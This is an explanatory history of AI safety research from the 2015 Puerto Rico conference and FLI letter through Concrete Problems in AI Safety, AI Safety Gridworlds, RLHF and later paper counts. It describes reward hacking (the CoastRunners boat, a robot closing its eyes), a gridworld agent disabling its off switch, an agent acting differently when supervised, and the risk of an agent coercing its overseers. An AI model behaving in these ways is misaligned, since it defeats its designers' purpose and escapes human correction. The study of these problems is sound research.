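None of the five was an established AI researcher, but most of their scientific committee were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven committee members, including Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008 and 2009, were also on the committee.

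The participants were a mixed group, according to their biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Richard Sutton and Tomaso Poggio came from universities. Google sent its general counsel and several researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, a former doctoral student of Hinton's. Bostrom brought several colleagues from Oxford, and Yudkowsky brought several from MIRI. Price came from CSER, and Howie Lempel came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which was investigating global catastrophic risks for a large donor. Economists, lawyers, Elon Musk and a few graduate students also attended. Two of the students, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the next year.

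FLI invited no reporters and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that FLI had planned the event for at least six months without telling the press, and that afterwards it would not at first release a full list of participants. The stated reason was to let people speak candidly. Privacy also made it safer to attend for researchers who feared association with "cranks", as Bostrom had put it. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that the participants were not usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

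The organisers built up gradually to the most contentious subject, a possible intelligence explosion. They gave the first afternoon to jobs and the economy. The next morning's speakers discussed whether and when human-level AI would come, and the organisers asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics for later. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came late on the second full day, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Tegmark said that by then people were ready to listen to each other. The last session was on law.

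Some of the AI researchers made claims as bold as the philosophers'. Sutton, in his overview of human-level AI, saw a significant chance that it would arrive within the audience's lifetimes, and expected that the machines "will not be under our control". Selman recalled that the members of the AAAI panel, six years earlier, had treated the subject as interesting but academic because "it's not going to happen".

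The participants produced a list of research topics and a letter recommending them, but they did not agree on a forecast or on any limit to research. The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and FLI announced it to the public on 11 January.

### The text of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces the letter, which is a few paragraphs long. The signatories begin with the field's recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles and other tasks. They then describe a feedback loop in which even small improvements to a system good enough to sell are worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research. They conclude that AI's effect on society will probably grow. Since civilisation is a product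 of intelligence, they think the benefits could be huge, and they call an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They therefore say that researchers should study how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

The letter's most substantial point is a polite criticism of the field. AI researchers had mostly developed techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". A good optimisation method, for example, works equally well for a useful objective and a disastrous one. The signatories recommended more research on making systems "robust and beneficial", saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Russell had already made the same point using the story of King Midas.

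An AI researcher who thought Bostrom entirely wrong could have agreed with every sentence of the letter. Its most alarming word is "pitfalls", and the words "risk", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear. It contains no date for human-level AI, no request to governments and no suggestion that anyone should slow down. The signatories cite the AAAI panel as a forerunner but leave out its scepticism.

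### The research priorities

The pitfalls were in an attached document with the same title as the letter. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), lists examples of the research they had in mind. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Hassabis, Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and many others at the conference had commented on the draft.

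The first and longer part covers short-term research. Economists could forecast which jobs machines would take over, and in what order, and study policies such as a basic income. Lawyers could work out who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the authors wrote, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the 20,000 lives saved. Other questions concerned privacy and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work.

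"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the problem of robustness for computer scientists into four topics: verification, validity, security and control. It used the same four headings in its second part, on long-term research.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | A mathematical proof that the core of an operating system, seL4, meets its specification | A proof that still holds after a system has modified itself many times |
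| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt so that it can collect it again | A very capable system that takes control of its own reward signal |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug of 2014 | A "container" for an AI system that might itself be dangerous |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | The handover from a car's automatic navigation to a human driver | A system that lets people switch it off or change its task |

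The difference between verification and validity matters most for the argument about AI risk. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Engineers can prove such a theorem and still get a harmful system if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner has the wrong requirement, which is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It meets that requirement by repeatedly dumping and collecting the same dirt. The designers should have specified a clean floor. Further proof would not have caught the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

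Software engineers already knew that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Russell and colleagues presented Bostrom's worry about goals as a severe case of this problem, and an AI researcher could start work on it without any opinion about superintelligence.

The long-term part is conditional on a "non-negligible" probability that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. Russell and colleagues thought that few researchers would confidently deny this, since similar denials had proved wrong. They cited Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. They also compared the research to home insurance, which people sensibly buy though they do not expect a fire.

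If *p* is the probability of a disaster and *L* the loss, a precaution that costs *c* and prevents a fraction *r* of the loss is worth buying when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. When *L* is very large, even a small *p* can justify the precaution. But the insurance comparison omits *r*, and many critics disagreed about *r*. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars amounts to the claim that *r* is still close to zero. The best answer to these critics was the list of research topics, because several of them, such as learning people's preferences by watching what they do, were already small research areas.

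The pages on long-term control are the closest to *Superintelligence*. The authors discussed two of Bostrom's instrumental goals, self-preservation and acquiring resources, and suggested work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. They turned to superintelligence and the intelligence explosion only at the end of the last section, where they first quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" and its view that more research would be worthwhile. They also quoted Horvitz's Stanford study on whether people could lose control of superintelligent systems and what research might prevent it.

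The document therefore presents much of Bostrom's case as a set of open technical questions, but leaves out his conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. Even so, some people had evidently found the agenda hostile, because the authors objected at the end to the label "anti-AI".

### Who signed, and when

CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported over 70 signatories. The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds by the next day. The total later passed 8,000, and the counter on FLI's website eventually reached 11,251. Those totals include artists, filmmakers, students and futurists, so they are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers.

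Russell headed the letter's list of signatories, followed by Dietterich, who was AAAI's president, and then Horvitz and Selman. Francesca Rossi, the president of the field's main international conference, also signed, as did Norvig, Mitchell, Sutskever and DeepMind's founders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed too. In 2009, AAAI's leaders had proposed reassuring the public about ideas like theirs.

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun are also on the list. LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and the three later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. None of them is named in the conference biographies or the group photograph, so they probably read the letter without having heard the discussion.

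LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were early signatories, but they may have signed after the launch. CSER's notice lists some twenty signatories but none of these three, which would be strange if all of them had already signed. AAAI's journal *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The journal's editor presented more than a hundred names as the earliest signatories, in the order in which they had signed, with LeCun eleventh, Hinton twelfth and Bengio thirteenth. That order is doubtful, because colleagues from DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford are grouped together and Tegmark, the letter's contact person, comes about hundredth. Someone had apparently sorted the names by prominence and employer.

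### Warning or reassurance

Journalists mostly treated the letter as a warning. AFP reported that leading scientists and entrepreneurs wanted to "prevent dangers to society". Gizmodo ran the headline *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, though its article explained that the signatories were not asking for a ban. Both stories featured Hawking and Musk prominently.

Krakovna was alarmed that reporters wrote almost only about superintelligence. She told Popular Science that FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". Selman described the letter as an attempt to calm the hysteria in the press and to draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software that digs too deep into an applicant's data. He said an AI takeover was one thing people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought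 "a few people" might try to define the problem properly.

Selman also doubted a sudden intelligence explosion for a technical reason: more computing power often improves performance surprisingly little. In many problems the number of possibilities doubles with each new variable. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more variables in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is a good argument against assuming that intelligence will grow in step with hardware, but a weaker one for safety, because people face the same barrier and a machine would not have to get far past it to outdo them.

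The writer in *Popular Science* agreed with Selman, called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused other journalists of lying about it. He said that only a tiny minority of researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence. Within days, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial and spoke of disasters from which civilisation might not recover. The writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, though the letter itself never mentions the subject.

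Supporters of the letter did not predict imminent danger either. CRASSH thought the conference and the letter might prove "a pivotal moment" in AI's development, but it also said that human-level AI was luckily still decades away, "or possibly even centuries", and that people would need the time to prepare.

Bostrom had mixed feelings about the broad coalition. When Khatchadourian asked him later that year about researchers' new interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he said he feared it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", but that it might also help connect the groups.

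### What a signature shows

Signing the letter was weak evidence that someone was worried about advanced AI, because many people who didn't share that worry also signed. Oren Etzioni, who polled AAAI fellows in 2016, signed the letter in 2015 and called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex" the same year. Moshe Vardi also signed, and a year later he objected to Bostrom's talk at AAAI. The two founders of the AI company Vicarious had signed by the day of the launch, and one of them had spoken in Puerto Rico. *Popular Science* asked them later that month what they were doing to guard against superintelligence, and concluded that the company was doing nothing.

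The deep learning leaders' own remarks support the same conclusion. Popular Science interviewed LeCun and Bengio for *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). LeCun thought Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". He considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but still wanted people to think about it and draw up guidelines, as biologists had done before genetic engineering was widely used. Bengio described his hypothesis about a wall of complexity. Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. All three could sign the letter in good conscience because it asked only for research, so their signatures cannot count as early endorsements of the 2023 statement, which named extinction in its single sentence.

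The list does show that by 2015 the most eminent people in AI were willing to sign alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky in support of a research agenda that covered the loss of control over AI. In 2012 Price had described the subject as a "flakey concern". If the stigma had remained as strong, some of these people would presumably have refused to sign, however mild the wording. Their signatures are evidence that research on the problem had become more respectable seven years before ChatGPT.

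The letter is weaker evidence that researchers could now speak freely about human extinction. The organisers had won their signatures with a text that avoided the subject, and the cool reception of Bostrom's AAAI talk in 2016 suggests that many researchers still disliked hearing about it. The organisers also can't take all the credit for the change. CRASSH, which had good reason to praise them, attributed the letter's timing to the recent success of deep learning, which had made effects on society that once "seemed far away" look pressing.

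## 2016: Concrete Problems in AI Safety

When Bostrom spoke to AI researchers in Phoenix in February 2016, Etzioni objected that the talk contained no data, and Dietterich asked what experiments could test the idea of an intelligence explosion. Four months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed experiments on a different part of Bostrom's case, the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. Its six authors were machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

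"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine learning system. It acknowledged that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". One critic it cited on this point was Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Bostrom's book the year before.

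Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. Designers may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects and "reward hacking". They may know the right objective but lack the resources to check it often (the problem of scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the agent may do harm because of what it has not learned, either while it explores or when conditions differ from its training.

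### The cleaning robot

The running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose it has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The robot earns 10 points for moving the box. It loses 2 points for time and energy if it takes the short route, which breaks the vase, and 4 if it goes around. Its total is 10 − 2 = 8 points if it breaks the vase and 10 − 4 = 6 if it doesn't, so it breaks the vase. If the designers subtract a penalty *p* for the breakage, the short route earns 8 − *p*, and the robot goes around when *p* is greater than 2.

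The penalty works if the designers have thought of the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything in an office that the robot should leave alone. Stuart Russell had made the same point about variables missing from an objective. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects that designers could reuse for many tasks.

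The obvious candidate is a penalty on any change. Suppose the robot loses *q* points for every object it moves or breaks. Moving the box now counts too, so the short route is worth 8 − 2*q*, the careful route 6 − *q*, and standing still 0. The robot takes the careful route only if *q* is between 2 and 6. If *q* is lower, it breaks the vase, and if *q* is higher, it does nothing. The designers would have to choose *q* without knowing what the robot will find in the room.

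Change is difficult to define. A robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its original state has a reason to stop people from changing it. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but stopping suddenly while carrying something heavy isn't really passive. What counts as change also depends on how the robot describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either a constant part of the room or a part that is always changing.

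Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. An existing metric called empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot could also lower its empowerment by smashing the vase now, which removes the option of smashing it later.

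In reward hacking, the agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If the designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If they reward it for using bleach, because a robot that cleans well uses a lot of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This last mistake is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. There were already real cases of reward hacking. In one, researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that would keep time, and it developed into a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

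The paper suggests about ten defences. Designers can cap the reward, combine several measures, or set up a second system to look for cases that the agent rates highly and a person would not. They can also leave deliberate loopholes as "trip wires" and stop the agent if it uses one. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes, and that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wires and avoid them while misbehaving less obviously. The second problem is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They also warn that if a person hands out the reward, the agent may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them" to get it.

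Scalable oversight concerns objectives that take too much time or effort to check every time. A cleaning robot's designers may want the user to be happy after inspecting the office for a few hours, but no user will do that after every practice run, so the designers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. Amodei and colleagues proposed that the agent should see its true reward only occasionally and learn which of the easier signals predict it. As a simple test, researchers could reveal the reward in a random 10% of practice runs and check whether the agent learns almost as fast as when it sees the reward in every run.

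An agent learns by trying things, so it needs to explore safely. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can write a rule for each danger they foresee, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too near the ground. In more complicated settings, they could let the agent practise in simulation, learn from human demonstrations, or explore only where it can recover from a mistake. They could also train it to avoid the worst outcomes instead of maximising its average reward. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers had studied this problem more than the other four.

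The last problem, distributional shift, arises when an agent works in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot that learned to clean factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well in most new conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings often did very poorly on noisy ones and often assigned high confidence to their errors.

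One standard remedy is to give each training example *x* the weight *p*\*(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is how common such examples were in training and *p*\* is how common they are in use. If 1% of the training recordings were noisy and half of those in use are, each noisy training recording gets a weight of 50. The system's behaviour on noisy recordings, half of its work, then depends on very few examples. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Designers usually have no labelled data from the new setting to check against, so the system can fail without anyone noticing.

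### From a philosophical worry to a research problem

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "operationalized" the concerns of philosophers such as Bostrom. They match three of its problems with older worries: side effects with Bostrom's example of a machine that harms everyone by making paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. The table lists such worries beside the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed.

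| Worry about a superintelligence | Problem in machine learning | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| It destroys things that its makers forgot to mention | Side effects | An agent moves a block through a room of randomly placed vases, with no instruction to avoid them |
| It takes control of its own reward | Reward hacking | An agent in a simulated world can distort its own perception and so appear to succeed |
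| People cannot judge what it does | Scalable oversight | An agent learns a task although it sees its reward only some of the time |

A doctoral student could run any of these experiments on an ordinary computer and report whether a new method did better than an old one. Russell and colleagues had also named technical problems in their 2015 research priorities, but spread them over law, economics and several branches of computer science. Amodei and colleagues wrote for people who trained neural networks, and they connected each problem to methods those people already used. Researchers had already written a lot about two of the problems, safe exploration and distributional shift.

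Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes and are not just the mistakes of careless designers. For example, an agent rarely observes its goal directly, so designers have to reward a proxy for it. They also expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" translated only half of Bostrom's argument. None of its experiments concerns an intelligence explosion, which Dietterich had asked about, or whether people could stop a powerful agent with a bad goal. The paper said only that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". Someone could therefore work on all five problems and still agree with Andrew Ng that it was too early to worry about dangerous AI.

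### The boat and the gridworlds

Six months after the paper, Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark described an unplanned case of reward hacking in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing computer game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. They had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

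DeepMind (2020) later gave the technical reason. Points along the way can make a task easier to learn, but they can also change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". To meet this condition, designers give every position *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and reward the agent with Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. Under this scheme, a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing, because the gains and losses around the circle cancel out, whereas the targets in *CoastRunners* gave points on every lap. Ng and Russell, who later disagreed about AI risk, worked out the potential-based condition with a colleague in 1999.

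The boat was harmless, and a better scoring rule would have fixed its behavior, but it showed that competent designers could make this kind of mistake without noticing. A short video showed this to people who would never have read Bostrom. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that people who argue that advanced AI is dangerous now cite such examples to make the premise about bad goals concrete.

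*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) then illustrated eight safety problems with nine small test environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. The DeepMind team included Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In every environment the agent receives a reward, but the researchers score it on a hidden measure of what they actually want. In five environments the reward and the hidden measure differ, so the agent has the wrong objective. In the other four they are the same, and the agent faces a different difficulty, such as a lake of lava whose edges move after training.

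One environment is about switching an agent off. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct path crosses a square where, half of the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the 100th step. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour to a button that disables the interruption. Suppose the direct path takes 6 steps and the detour 10. The direct path earns 44 points half of the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28. The detour always earns 40, so an agent that maximises its average reward disables its own off switch. The hidden measure excludes the interrupted runs, so the direct path scores higher on it, by 44 to 40. Bostrom had argued that a machine would resist being switched off whatever its goal, and here simple arithmetic gives the same result without assuming superintelligence.

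Another environment has a forbidden shortcut. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent loses 30 points if it uses the shortcut while the supervisor is there. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long way round every time. They noted that Bostrom had discussed a similar problem, which he called the treacherous turn, and they compared the problem in their environment to the diesel cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests.

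Leike and colleagues trained two recent types of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. Both did badly on the hidden measure where it differed from the reward, and they struggled to get the maximum reward in the other four environments. We can learn little about real systems from the failures on the hidden measure, which Leike and colleagues said were to be expected because neither agent had any mechanism for finding out what the researchers wanted. The gridworlds were more useful as a common test, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them among its field's benchmarks.

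### Learning from human preferences, and ChatGPT

OpenAI had suggested that a little human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, turned that idea into a working method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In the introduction, they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger of a mismatch between human values and a machine's objective, and said that communicating people's real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing it.

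In this method, the agent starts by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards it predicts instead of on a reward function that someone wrote. The agent then produces new clips for the person to compare, and the cycle repeats.

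The reward model gives each clip a total predicted reward, *R*₁ or *R*₂, and from these it calculates the probability that a person will prefer clip 1:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is about 73%. If people keep choosing clip 2, training raises the estimate for behaviour like that in clip 2 and lowers it for behaviour like that in the other clip. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

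The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. An agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that had access to the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of the seven Atari games tested, but it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. People can easily recognise a good backflip, even though it is hard to define one in a formula or demonstrate one to a robot with a single leg.

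Christiano and colleagues also reported a new version of reward hacking. When they collected all the human comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task, and the agent exploited the gap. In *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. They concluded that people must keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

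People can recognise good writing, like a backflip, more easily than they can define it. In 2020 a group that again included Christiano and Amodei used human comparisons to train a language model to summarise texts, and OpenAI later trained models to follow instructions in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both steps. OpenAI then used this method to train ChatGPT, slightly changing how it collected the data. A model that has only learned to predict the next word may respond to a question with more questions, since many texts continue like that, but human feedback taught ChatGPT to answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the method is useful because people can already judge an answer to a complex request more easily than they can write one.

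Safety research therefore helped to make the product that alarmed Bengio and others in 2023, though it is hard to say how much. ChatGPT's knowledge and fluency came mainly from the huge body of text it was trained on, and human feedback made these abilities easy for anyone to use. The idea of learning from comparisons was also several years old in 2017. Christiano and colleagues said they followed the basic approach of a 2012 paper and that their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning. Other researchers would probably have done this eventually, because the method is commercially valuable. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that progress on scalable oversight would be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of safety.

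This history makes it harder to treat the early academic work and the arrival of capable language models as fully independent explanations of the 2023 shift. If safety researchers brought ChatGPT forward by a year or two, they also brought forward the alarm that followed. But this would be an unusual kind of influence, because it doesn't require anyone to have found the arguments about AI risk convincing.

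### The price of acceptance

Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with setting the early technical agenda of AI safety. Five years later, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) described the field as still "nascent", with no conference of its own. It also found that workshops and panels on AI safety had become regular events at the largest AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, whereas in 2016 a single talk by Bostrom at AAAI had caused a controversy.

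Researchers gained this acceptance by saying little about the most extreme risk. Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence only to set it aside and when listing the work of others. Leike and colleagues were a little more open, and said that they had chosen their problems with very powerful future agents in mind, but the worst outcome in their gridworlds is a robot falling into water. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They had reviewed five agendas, including one from MIRI with "superintelligence" in its title. They were well placed to judge, since Andrew Critch worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley and David Krueger had commented on a draft of *Concrete Problems*.

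Critch and Krueger suggested several reasons why researchers seldom wrote about existential risk from AI. Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do. The idea of existential risk from AI had first become popular in science fiction, which put some academics off. And most research that might reduce existential risk also applies to smaller problems, so researchers tend to use those problems to explain their work "for the sake of concreteness". Critch and Krueger cited *Concrete Problems* for this last reason, though they called the overlap "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to useful collaborations.

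They also warned that a safety method may work on today's systems but fail on much more powerful ones, and that its early success would then give people "a false sense of security". Nobody can tell from a gridworld which methods will keep working. To find out, researchers have to discuss what more powerful systems might be like, and the 2016 wording had encouraged them to leave that out.

Other critics thought the paper was too far from the real world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the five problems against actual cases to look for what the framework misses. One likely weakness is that Amodei and colleagues traced every accident to a system's technical design, although the people and organisations that use a system can also cause accidents.

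This silence about extinction probably had a mixed effect on the 2023 shift. A machine learning researcher who followed the technical literature from 2016 to 2020 would have learned that objectives go wrong in surprising ways, which is an essential premise of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but would have found little about the rest of that argument. The literature may therefore have prepared people to be persuaded later without persuading them at the time. It also gave them respectable work to do on the problem, but did little to make extinction acceptable to discuss.

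### What safety papers study now

Two recent counts show how the field has developed, though neither covers the years before 2020. Roytburg and Miller searched more than 100,000 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. About 83% of collaborations between authors were within one of the two fields.

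In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) defined safety research more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 34 papers (0.5%) were about safety in 2020, compared with 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when safety papers overtook ethics papers. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT. If the early academic work had steadily converted machine learning researchers, there should have been more safety papers at the main conferences by 2020, even under a narrow definition.

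Silva and Oduro also sorted the 2,182 safety papers by their main subject.

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
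| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Theory of agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 81 | 3.7% |

Of the five problems of 2016, only scalable oversight appears under its own name in Silva and Oduro's count. They leave out much of the work on distributional shift and safe exploration because they class the reliability of narrow systems separately and treat cautious reinforcement learning as general machine learning. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller's earlier study had called safety research met Silva and Oduro's definition. The largest subject in the count, interpretability, was not one of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned it only as a related topic, which they called transparency.

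Silva and Oduro mainly complain that safety research neglects people whom AI already harms. Only 8 of the 2,182 abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. They were also surprised by how few papers deal directly with catastrophe. The 28 papers in the second-to-last row of the table cover the dangers that AI companies and governments now usually cite to explain why safety matters. The true amount of such research is larger, because the count leaves out workshops, preprints and companies' own reports. Some work on interpretability or oversight also has the same long-term purpose, even if the abstract doesn't mention it.

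## 2015 to 2019: funding, institutions and standing

Before 2015, work on AI risk received very little money. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million a year, and MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). A doctoral student who wanted to run the experiments in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would also have needed a supervisor, a salary and somewhere to present the results. Donors and technology companies began to provide these between 2015 and 2019.

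### The 2015 grants

In January 2015, within days of the open letter from Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He explained that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Many of the signatories did not share his worry, but he took their signatures as an endorsement and donated on that basis.

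When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) then invited proposals, about 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). Reviewers asked for full proposals from roughly the strongest quarter, and in July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. That is some $2.3 million a year, roughly what MIRI and Bostrom's institute had between them.

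| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Thomas Dietterich, president of AAAI | AI systems that act cautiously when they meet something their designers never anticipated |
| Manuela Veloso, former president of AAAI | AI systems that explain their decisions to people |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Learning what people want from what they do, although they often act irrationally |
| Paul Christiano | Systems that act as a human operator would have acted if consulted |
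| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values |
| Heather Roff | Human control over autonomous weapons |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Keeping AI's economic effects beneficial |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy ($1.5 million) |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | AI and the future of work ($69,000) |

Some of the projects were about superintelligence, but many could be understood without knowing anything about it. Evans's project, for example, addressed a flaw in programs that infer people's preferences from their choices. These programs usually assume that people choose as well as they can. If a student puts off revising and fails an exam, such a program may infer that the student wanted to fail. Evans proposed to build procrastination and poor planning into the program's model of people, and then to compare its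 inferences with people's own accounts of what they wanted.

The standard way for an AI system to choose is to take the action with the best average outcome across the possibilities it knows about. Dietterich wanted a system that would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the best of the rest, and ask people for help when it did not know enough.

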